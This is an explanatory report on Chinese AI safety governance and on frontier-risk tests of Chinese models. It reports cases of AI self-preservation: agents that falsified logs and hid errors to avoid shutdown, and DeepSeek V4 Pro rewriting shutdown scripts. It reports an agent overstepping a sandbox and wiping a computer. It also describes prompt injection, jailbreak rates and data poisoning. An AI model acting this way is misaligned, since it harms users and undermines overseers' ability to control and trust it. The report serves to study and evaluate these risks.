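| Data | Attackers poisoning training data or an agent's memory | Leaks of personal information; false statements about individuals; poor labelling |
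| Computing and supply chain | Theft of model weights; hijacking of training | Foreign export controls that cut off chips, software, tools and services |
| Robots and other physical systems | Failures that spread through a group of machines | Emotional dependence; unclear responsibility for accidents |
| Cybersecurity | Agents that launch attacks on their own initiative | Defences that cannot keep up with AI-assisted attackers |

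The framework lists illegal information in several places as a possible result of technical problems. Attackers may insert hidden instructions to make a model produce it, or a model may produce it after learning from unsuitable training data. The framework therefore still covers content security even where the subject is engineering. These entries are the most familiar in the list to a Chinese company that already has to filter such content.

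In its entry on supply chains, TC260 condemns "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to block the global supply of AI components. It lists such controls as a security risk, although American officials defend their own chip controls as a security measure. Losing access to chips could interrupt a service, which is a different kind of danger from a model that resists shutdown. A chip shortage might even slow the development of such models.

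Nothing suggests that TC260 ordered the list by severity. Invented facts come before deceptive models, but both belong to the same group. Sheehan and Singer similarly noted that version 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks without making clear how the Party ranked them. They expected control over political content to remain the main concern, because it had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

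### How the grading works

The framework addresses this problem in an appendix on grading principles. Regulators are to assess a risk by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and then choose measures to match. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's CCTV News, says the framework puts more emphasis than earlier versions on matching measures to the level of risk.

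This approach differs from a capability threshold. Suppose a laboratory has a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen, but only 30 researchers use it. A Western developer with a threshold for biological weapons would judge the model by what it can do, largely regardless of how many people use it. Under the Chinese principles, the model would rank high for intelligence but low for scale. Its final grade would depend on how a regulator combined the factors and whether the regulator treated biological research as a sensitive setting.

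A mediocre chatbot with 300 million users would have the opposite profile. The number of users is a sensible factor for many harms, since a biased answer does more damage when millions of people see it, but it is a poor guide to the risk of biological weapons, where one user may be enough. Regulators could solve this by basing the grade on a single ability when that ability is dangerous enough, but they would then need tests for it.

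Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading AI risks. The framework calls for industry regulators to adapt its grading system to their own fields. A health regulator might therefore grade a model differently from a transport regulator, and neither would necessarily be responsible for assessing whether a general-purpose model could help with weapons.

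### What the framework obliges anyone to do

In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained that the framework is guidance and not mandatory law. A developer whose model deceives its testers therefore has no duty under the framework to tell the authorities. California and the EU both require developers to report some incidents of this kind.

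Wen added that regulators can still judge companies against the framework when supervising them, and that following it may win customers' trust. Its use in supervision could matter because companies depend on the regulator's goodwill. But the basic security standard gets its force from a filing procedure, and the framework has no equivalent.

The framework's division of responsibilities is also general: government departments should improve rules, standards and monitoring, and companies should build safety into every stage from design to retirement. Its longest appendix gives more detailed advice on managing agents, though it too is guidance.

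Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC centre that helped to write version 3.0, told the broadcaster that China still lacked regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The basic security standard already covers most of these problems, which suggests that even the existing requirements lack adequate tests. Wang did not mention testing whether models would help with weapons or deceive people.

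Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Such a system could eventually test for dangerous capabilities, but for now the problems that the police inspections found in 2026 give some reason for doubt.

### From guidance to standards

The framework would matter more if TC260 turned its warnings into standards. Sheehan and Singer expected this to happen faster than in the United States, where NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk plays a similar role. They argued that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, because TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event and the previous version had already led to plans for new standards.

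The framework can instead be read as mostly diplomacy. TC260 describes the first version as implementing the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, and every version has an official English translation. Version 3.0 also came out shortly before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* linked the two in the headline of its analysis. The two purposes are compatible, and the standards that follow the framework are better evidence of China's intentions than where or in what language it was published.

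TC260 published its plan for those standards, the draft AI Safety Standards System, in January 2025. It listed 24 current and future standards, according to Concordia AI. The committee had already approved or begun work on standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It also planned new ones on loss of control, agents, risk assessment and safety alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions). One proposal was a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone was working on it.

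The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024, with a working group on safety and governance. A draft plan from March 2025 included standards on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), risk classification and the safety of agents, which the committee hoped to complete within two to three years. The committee deals with industry standards, which rank below national ones, and its work may overlap with TC260's.

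By October 2025, the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer could cite were those on labelling AI-generated content. These support their argument that the framework leads to real rules, but labelling is also the part of the programme closest to China's long-standing concern with online information. Labels are also much easier to specify, since an inspector can check whether a video carries one, while there is no agreed test for whether a model will remain under human control.

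The most recent plan dates from early November 2026. China's economic planning agency is preparing safety standards that cover AI systems from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports including Bloomberg's. The agency also plans laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and promises to review the rules regularly and replace outdated ones. The plan is likely to affect companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

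Standards that apply from development onward could cover models that a laboratory keeps for its own researchers, which would close one of the largest gaps in the Chinese system. AiSeek's summary contains no text of the standards, no timetable and no explanation of how anyone would measure compliance, so it is too early to describe the planned protections, as some coverage did, as among the most comprehensive anywhere against AI escaping human control. The summary also does not link the plan to TC260, so it is unclear whether the committee's earlier proposals will become part of the plan.

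At a press conference on 24 November, officials at SAMR, the market regulator, said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, including 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). They also announced that China and several other countries had developed a proposed international guideline on the risks of generative AI. They gave deepfakes and model poisoning as examples of these risks.

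## Chinese rules for AI agents and AI emergencies

Chinese authorities have written practical instructions for emergencies at companies that run AI services and for AI agents that act on people's computers. The basic security standard barely covers either situation. In both, a system's actions can be dangerous as well as its output.

### The emergency response guide

China added AI to its emergency planning in 2025. The State Council's revised National Emergency Response Plan, issued in February, mentions AI security alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and epidemics. In April, President Xi Jinping called for applying emergency management to AI. On 22 September, TC260 released a guide for companies that provide generative AI services. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, the guide closely follows China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents.

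The guide covers three groups of incidents. Content incidents involve the illegal and harmful information defined in existing AI standards. Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoning. Cyberattacks include tampering with a model or overloading a service until it fails.

A company grades an incident by the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. There are four levels, from "general" to "especially major", the same scale China uses for natural disasters and industrial accidents. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of the second-highest level. The example for the highest level is a content harm, large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

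The work has four phases. Suppose a hospital chatbot starts showing patients other people's records. In the preparation phase, the company should already have formed a response team, held drills and kept its test questions up to date. In the monitoring phase, automatic alerts on the model's outputs and traffic should reveal the leak. In the response phase, the company grades the incident and activates a plan, then contains the damage, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model. It also notifies the regulator if the incident is significant. In the final phase, it reviews the causes and revises its procedures.

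The guide contains almost nothing on frontier risks. It refers briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and lists an AI that shares hacking or data theft techniques as an example of a content incident. It does not mention loss of control or help with biological weapons.

The grading would also work poorly for a near miss. If a company found that its chatbot had explained how to make a pathogen more infectious, but nobody had yet used the answer, the service would still be running and the company would have lost no business. A regulator could count the potential harm to society, but the criteria are much better suited to damage that has already happened. The European code, by contrast, requires companies to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt.

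TC260's practice guides are advisory, and the law does little to make up for this. In October 2025, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. In it, the state promises better risk monitoring and assessment but places no new duties on developers. Still, a company that can suspend a service quickly and knows whom to call would also be better prepared for an emergency involving frontier AI. Some researchers have proposed adding frontier tests to the same four phases.

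### The OpenClaw warnings

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can install on their own computers or run through a cloud provider. It connects to a language model and can read files, browse the web, send messages and run programs. Companies and some local governments in China adopted it in early 2026, and its rapid spread worried several agencies.

The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued the first warning on 5 February, citing "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of the agent. The emergency centre CNCERT followed in mid-March with a longer list of dangers. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's lobster mascot. According to AI Safety in China, WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times.

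CNCERT's main example was prompt injection. A user might ask OpenClaw to summarise a web page that contains hidden text telling the agent to send the user's passwords to a stranger. CNCERT also warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand what its user wanted, that plugins (add-ons that give it new abilities) might be malicious, and that attackers could exploit known flaws in the software. The state security ministry added that OpenClaw could help spread misinformation.

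Of these risks, only misinformation is a content risk in the usual Chinese sense. A model could therefore answer every test question in the basic security standard correctly and still leak a password or install a malicious plugin.

The authorities then moved from warnings to instructions. Some state bodies restricted their own staff's use of the agent. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a practice guide covering OpenClaw from installation to removal. The AI Industry Alliance concentrated on cloud providers, collecting good practices and running security tests. Cloud providers are a sensible target because a few companies host many of OpenClaw's users, and nobody can recall open-source software from every computer.

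Some of this work had begun earlier. In early February, thirteen Chinese companies signed agent safety commitments led by the alliance. Drafters were also preparing a national standard on agent security and an industry standard for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools. OpenClaw made the subject more urgent. The warnings dealt with agents that attackers had tricked or that had misread their users, and none covered agents that deliberately resist their users.

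### TC260's report on agents

On 20 March, TC260 set up a working group devoted to AI safety. It had previously covered AI safety in a group that also handled subjects such as quantum computing. The new group's chair, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at its first meeting. Agent safety was one of six priorities TC260 announced for 2026.

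The committee also published a 90-page report that identifies 11 security threats to agents. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says the report groups them by four abilities: perception, planning, memory and action. An agent booking a business trip uses all four when it reads an airline's website, works out the steps, recalls the traveller's passport number and pays. A fault or an attack at any of these points could spoil the booking, and a corrupted memory could also spoil later ones.

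Most of the report concerns risks that companies already face, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It proposes countermeasures for each threat, including "behavioral scope and autonomy constraints", which limit what an agent may do and how far it may go on its own, and "system intervention mechanisms", which let someone step in.

Concordia AI takes these two measures as a sign of some concern about losing human control. They are weak evidence of that concern, since a bank would want both just to stop an agent from making wrong payments. Zhou's remark shows more directly that someone in charge of the work is considering frontier risks. Concordia AI has joined the working group, which gives it good access but also an interest in the group's success.

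The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. They include standards on testing agents, connecting them securely, managing groups of agents and classifying their uses. A general security framework for agents is first on the list and will probably be published first.

### Which decisions an agent may take

In May 2026, the CAC, the state planning agency and industry authorities issued China's first national policy on agents. According to Forkast, a news site, developers must sort an agent's possible decisions into three groups: those only the user can make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make by itself. A shopkeeper's agent might sort invoices by itself, ask before paying one and leave any decision about a loan to the shopkeeper. Users keep the right to know what the agent decides and the final say over its actions. In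 its official explanation, the CAC lists "loss of behavioral control" as a risk, along with privacy leaks and unauthorised operations.

Forkast calls these rules a regulation, while MLex calls them a policy framework whose controls depend on the setting and the potential risk. If MLex is right, enforcement will probably depend on later rules. The policy is also a plan for growth, and Geopolitechs points out that it covers almost every major sector, including courts, public security and the guidance of public opinion. In those settings, the "user" who keeps the final say would often be an official rather than the person the decision affects.

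A June guide for assistant agents gives more technical detail. Xinhua's website and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, led the drafting. Xinhua reports that the guide sets requirements for each stage of an agent's work:

- Tools: the agent reaches them through a controlled gateway, with the fewest permissions it needs.
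- Execution: it works in a sandbox, and a person reviews high-risk operations.
- Cooperation: agents verify one another's identity, and the operator monitors how the group behaves.

The guide has five levels, from basic protection to defence against advanced and persistent attackers. Unlike capability thresholds, these levels rate a product's protections rather than what the model could do. The guide's test methods go beyond those of the basic security standard. Besides reading documents, assessors check how the agent is set up and try to break into it through penetration tests.

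The guide also covers content security. Under it, government agents need ideological review as well as human review, and it recommends authoritative sources to keep an agent's answers accurate and its values acceptable. Xinhua's report proposes the agency's own news archive as such a source, so Xinhua, one of the guide's main drafters, stands to gain from the recommendation.

Human intervention is harder to require by law. A December 2025 draft regulation on AI companions would have required providers to have a person take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The final version, in force since 15 July 2026, instead requires "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. According to AI Safety in China, the final text dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. Requiring human approval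 for thousands of an agent's actions a day would pose the same problem, and people who approve requests all day may stop reading them.

### The agent appendix of Governance Framework 3.0

By September, agents had become a central subject of the Governance Framework. TC260 gave them their own appendix, titled "Agentic AI risk management framework" in the official English version, which takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese version. Wen Yuheng, the law professor who described version 3.0 as guidance, told the state broadcaster that agents' actions in the virtual world now have tangible effects in the real one, according to interview excerpts in China Daily.

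The main text names four kinds of agent risk:

| Risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Someone steals an agent's credentials or impersonates it, or its owner grants it too much access |
| Reasoning and planning | The agent misreads its instructions, drifts from its task or has its goal hijacked |
| Use of tools | An attacker takes over a tool or corrupts the data it returns |
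| Memory | The agent keeps what it should not, remembers wrongly, or has its memory poisoned or stolen |

Careless owners and outside attackers cause many of the problems on the framework's list of agent risks. The framework puts the behaviour closest to loss of control, such as refusing instructions or deceiving testers, under model risks. A company that relied only on the list of agent risks could therefore miss the risk that its agent would not stop when told to.

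### Mistakes, overreach and resistance

How closely the Chinese measures match Western concerns depends on the kind of failure. For example, an agent might delete a year of email because it misunderstood "clear my inbox". Its owner could stop it if they noticed in time, and a rule that it must ask before deleting anything would probably prevent the loss. The Chinese rules on authorisation suit this case well, but the Western frontier frameworks would not treat it as loss of control.

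An agent that oversteps its permissions is harder to classify. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, gave an example at a computing conference that China Youth Daily covered in October 2026. A student had asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. The newspaper says the agent broke through its isolation, but the agent may have had access to the whole computer from the start. In that case, the "sandbox" was only an instruction, and stricter permissions would have saved the data.

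In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the same kind of overreach became a serious incident because the models could enter another company's systems. Limits on permissions therefore help against loss of control, even if their drafters were thinking about deleted files, because they restrict what an agent can do whether it is confused, hijacked or acting against its owner's wishes.

Resisting correction is closest to what the European code means by loss of control, and an agent that does so may act against the person trying to stop it. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten advanced models in situations where only a harmful act would complete the task. AI Safety in China reports that eight of the models misbehaved in more than 65 percent of cases. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The researchers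 designed the situations to force a hard choice, so the rates do not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

Human approval is a weak defence against such an agent, because the person approving its actions may be reading a false log. An off switch works only if the agent cannot tamper with it, as in TC260's example of the altered shutdown script. The operator would need to keep logs and shutdown controls on a separate system, and test whether the agent interferes with them when a shutdown would leave its task unfinished.

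Chinese specialists disagree about how much to worry about an agent's own aims. At the same conference, Wei Tao, chief technology security officer of the financial technology company Ant Group, said that people in security never worry about how bad an agent is, because they see it as clever but childish and easily misled. Another speaker proposed that AI should be allowed to plan but not to rewrite its ultimate goals, to improve itself but not to approve its own evolution, and never to expand its own resources or permissions. These limits are much closer to the Western idea of loss of control than the OpenClaw warnings are, but they are a conference proposal, and a regulator would still need a way to test them.

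The mandatory agent standard the CAC is preparing could require such tests. If it covers only permissions and user confirmation, an agent could pass without anyone trying to switch it off mid-task.

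## Frontier risk tests of Chinese models

Chinese, American and British organisations have tested many Chinese models for dangerous capabilities, which the basic security standard does not measure. The results give little reason to think that content rules also protect against frontier risks. The Chinese models have generally been less capable of causing severe harm than the leading American ones, but their safeguards have often been weaker.

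### Yellow and red lines

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which resembles the safety frameworks of Western companies. Its thresholds are red lines, which mark outcomes the framework treats as intolerable, and yellow lines, which mark specific threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes.

The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model as usual but should keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

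To draw the lines, evaluators consider where people use the model, who might cause harm and which ability would help them. For a biological attack, these might be a chatbot open to anyone, a small extremist group and skill at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Having few users does not make a dangerous model look safer under this method, as it does under the grading in TC260's Governance Framework. But the lines are preliminary proposals, and no company has to stop work when its model crosses one.

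Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the method to 18 models. Eight came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, nine from American companies and one from Mistral AI. The tests included hacking exercises, faulty laboratory protocols for the models to correct, and conversations in which a model tried to change someone's opinion. In another test, an agent could set up a working copy of itself on a different machine.

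| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between agents | No rating, because the risk depends on more than one model's abilities |

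No model crossed a red line. The biological result is the hardest to interpret, because the laboratory said it needed a more detailed study of possible attacks before making a firmer claim. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier and responded by applying stronger safeguards. The laboratory could only recommend that developers do the same.

These ratings do not separate Chinese models from foreign ones. The laboratory found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models, which it considered a reason for more attention.

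A new version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. It updated five of the seven areas and tested 13 models, eight of them Chinese. The models could solve easy and moderately hard hacking exercises but failed those that needed extended planning, and they rarely recovered from their own errors. Five months later, however, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the simulated 32-step network attack once.

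The researchers also found that flawed examples making up only 1 to 5 percent of the training data were enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated topics. A training set could pass the Chinese content check and still have this effect, because the check screens for the 31 listed risks and not for examples that teach bad behaviour.

Liu and colleagues found that safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection when agents change their own memory and tools as they work. They had more success against manipulation, with a training method that reduced shifts in opinion by up to 62 percent, but the new persuasion tests measured how far models influenced other models, which may not predict their effect on people.

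The laboratory has an interest in its methods becoming standard practice. Its director, Zhou Bowen, is one of the report's authors and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. His position could help bring the tests into Chinese standards, but he would be judging work from his own laboratory.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks frontier risks as companies release new models. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four risks: cyber offence, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform scores models on capability and safety and gives them a Risk Index for each kind of risk.

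Over the year, the highest Risk Index reached by any model to date rose by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. A single model can set a record, so these figures do not show that the typical model became riskier. A 50 percent rise in the index also does not mean that a catastrophe became 50 percent more likely.

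The differences between companies did not follow national lines. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply for biological risks. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply in the Grok models of the American company xAI.

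Safeguards were weak across much of the industry. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of models refused more than four-fifths, and 35 percent refused fewer than a fifth. Another test used 31 kinds of jailbreak and scored models out of 100. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One plausible reason is that a company can train a model to refuse questions about toxins much as it trains one to refuse requests for separatist slogans. It is harder to train an agent not to conceal a mistake during a long task, because each action may look acceptable on its own.

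Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July 2026. Concordia AI then reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This increase is much larger than the one in the first report, but changes in the tests or the scale may explain some of it, so the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable. Models had also become much more capable. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that in April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

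Concordia AI is independent of the government, but it helped write the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory uses, belongs to TC260's working group and sells advice on AI safety. It therefore benefits when companies and officials take frontier risks seriously.

### Tests by a Chinese government think tank

CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, has less reason to exaggerate the faults of Chinese models. In November 2025 it published an assessment of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. According to Concordia AI, CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

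The assessment covered both ordinary faults, such as incorrect code, and deliberate misuse. When people without expertise asked for attack code in plain language, the models produced functional code in 32.7 percent of attempts. The code in 9.5 percent of outputs could have caused real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced methods to bypass their safeguards, and resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

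These results are important evidence because they come from a Chinese state institution and concern companies that must also meet China's content rules. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

CAICT has since widened its own tests with AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, which added deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. But AI Safety in China notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. The first results concerned agents on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks, a more serious problem that an assessment of content alone would have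 missed.

ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how companies register for these assessments and how CAICT issues certificates and publicises results. A company that expects to do badly can choose not to register. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, so a hospital choosing a coding model could not have found out which two CAICT had rated as high risk. The institute also belongs to the ministry responsible for developing the industry, which may make it reluctant to embarrass a leading company.

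### American and British tests

CAISI, the American testing body, names the models it tests and publishes much of its method. It also has clear interests, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and the commerce secretary presented its first DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates".

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

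Later Chinese models did better on some of these measures. In July 2026 CAISI found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and that jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models in the test, but far more than the American ones.

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 gives the clearest comparison of cyber capabilities. The comparison uses ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, and the simulated company network. UK AISI and CAISI reported the results for the two Chinese models and the average progress of leading American models through the network. The American average for ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study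 shows*.

| | ExploitBench score | Average step reached out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Leading American models | 76% | 28.5 |

In ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is letting an attacker run any code they like. The leading American models achieved it in 20 of 41 tasks on average, but the testers had switched off some of these models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the offensive tasks.

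Other comparisons measure the gap in months. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. A gap of a few months gives defenders some time to fix their systems but does not strengthen the Chinese models' safeguards.

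### Downloaded models and filtered services

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the refusals trained into it, but not the filters that the company runs on its own servers.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and tested the model on its own computers. It warned that results might differ on Z.ai's own service, especially for safeguards. In the biology comparison, the American models were tested with the filters that ordinary users encounter, while GLM-5.2 had only its built-in refusals. The comparison therefore does not show whether Z.ai's public service is less safe than an American one.

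The method still makes sense for judging what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker who runs the model privately has no reason to add filters. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because its tests used only prompts, and users can also modify the weights to remove refusals.

Concordia AI's more recent *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the model both with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an earlier version of the same model. The assessment covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European code specifies all of these as well as radiological and nuclear risks, which the assessment did not cover.

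The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest models in every area. It could help someone find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It exceeded human baselines on some biology tests and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences. It was worse at covert manipulation than the earlier version because people could spot its attempts more easily.

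How well the model's safeguards worked depended heavily on how people used it. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gains for biological risks. The model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models when the guardrails were on, but broke safety rules much more often without them.

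In the loss-of-control tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases, and in 12 percent when the guardrails were on. It often recognised that it was being tested, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of what it would do in ordinary use. Even so, a filter for forbidden text might miss a small change to a script.

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. Concordia AI states that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. These terms help protect this report from DeepSeek's influence, but a tester that hopes for more work from developers may still be reluctant to criticize them too harshly.

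### Whether content rules made a difference

In December 2025, CAISI described DeepSeek's R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The same model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, so strong control over political answers does not guarantee strong protection against misuse.

Content rules may still have some effect. R1-0528 was also the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the training that made its political answers stricter may have slightly improved its other refusals. One model is not enough evidence to tell, especially since DeepSeek's engineers could have changed many other things at the same time.

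CAISI's test results for Kimi K2 Thinking give another reason for doubt. When CAISI asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English. If political restrictions carry over poorly from one language to another, they may carry over even less to a different subject, such as virology.

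The timing of the changes also suggests that content rules were not the main cause. China kept the same 31 risks and the same 90 percent pass mark for answers from 2024 onwards, but the risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax first rose and then fell. Companies may have followed the rules more carefully over time, but unchanged rules do not easily explain changes in both directions. New abilities and specific work on safeguards are more likely causes.

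A simple comparison of American and Chinese models cannot isolate the effect of regulation because their developers differ in too many other ways. Most of the Chinese models in these tests are open-weight, several are less capable, and their developers may spend less on safety. A weaker model can be safer because it cannot complete an attack, even if it does not refuse to try.

Concordia AI, CAICT and CAISI have compared finished models, which can show how safe those models are but not how much of their safety came from the content rules. A better experiment would train two copies of one model, one with the examples a company uses to prepare for the Chinese content assessment and one without. Testers would then give both copies the same questions about weapons, jailbreaks and agent tasks, in Chinese and English.

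Content rules may help indirectly by giving companies the tools and staff for other safeguards. A provider that already screens millions of questions for separatism could also screen for questions about pathogens. The guardrail results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest that such filters could be much more effective on the public service than on copies of the model running elsewhere.

### What companies promise and publish

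Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety promises. Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and seventeen companies signed the Chinese pledge that December. Outsiders need published test results to judge whether companies keep these promises, but few are available.

The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

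The count treats a small variant of an old model the same as a new flagship, so it may make the companies' record on their most dangerous models look worse than it is. Companies could also have run tests privately, but those would not help a hospital or a foreign regulator decide whether to trust the model.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, based partly on a survey. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer it, and neither did the Western companies xAI and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers found the whole industry weakest on existential safety, which includes keeping very capable systems under human control.

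Some Chinese companies did more in the second half of 2026. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment, similar to what the European code requires, although it has not signed the code. But the code requires a safety report around the time of release, and if "0813" in the model's name refers to 13 August, the assessment appeared more than three months after the model.

Z.ai, by contrast, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. NIST confirms that Z.ai later published them. The delay shows that a Chinese developer can treat a dangerous capability as a reason to change a release, as Western frameworks require. But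 two weeks is half the testing time that the European code suggests giving evaluators, and once the weights were public, Z.ai could no longer control how people used them.

Moonshot faces the same problem with Kimi. In October, three months after the British and American tests of K3, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot was restricting Kimi's use for cyber offence. Moonshot had planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, so new restrictions on its own service would not affect anyone who had already downloaded the model.

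## Could China's security standard be extended to frontier risks?

China already requires companies to pass an assessment before launching a public chatbot. Zhang and colleagues propose using the same assessment for catastrophic risks. The six researchers, four of them at Chinese universities, presented the idea in June 2026 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. One of them, Geng Hong of Fudan University, shares a name with one of the main drafters of the basic security standard. CSET's translation of the standard also lists Fudan as a drafting organisation, so Geng probably helped write the text that the proposal would change.

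### The proposal

Before a launch, the standard requires documentation, such as records of training data, and tests of the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues would add to both.

- **Documents:** the provider would keep a frontier safety framework. At a minimum, it would name several capability thresholds above the current model's level and the safeguards the provider would add at each.
- **Tests:** the provider would run dangerous capability evaluations, for instance Shanghai AI Laboratory's, and report the results.

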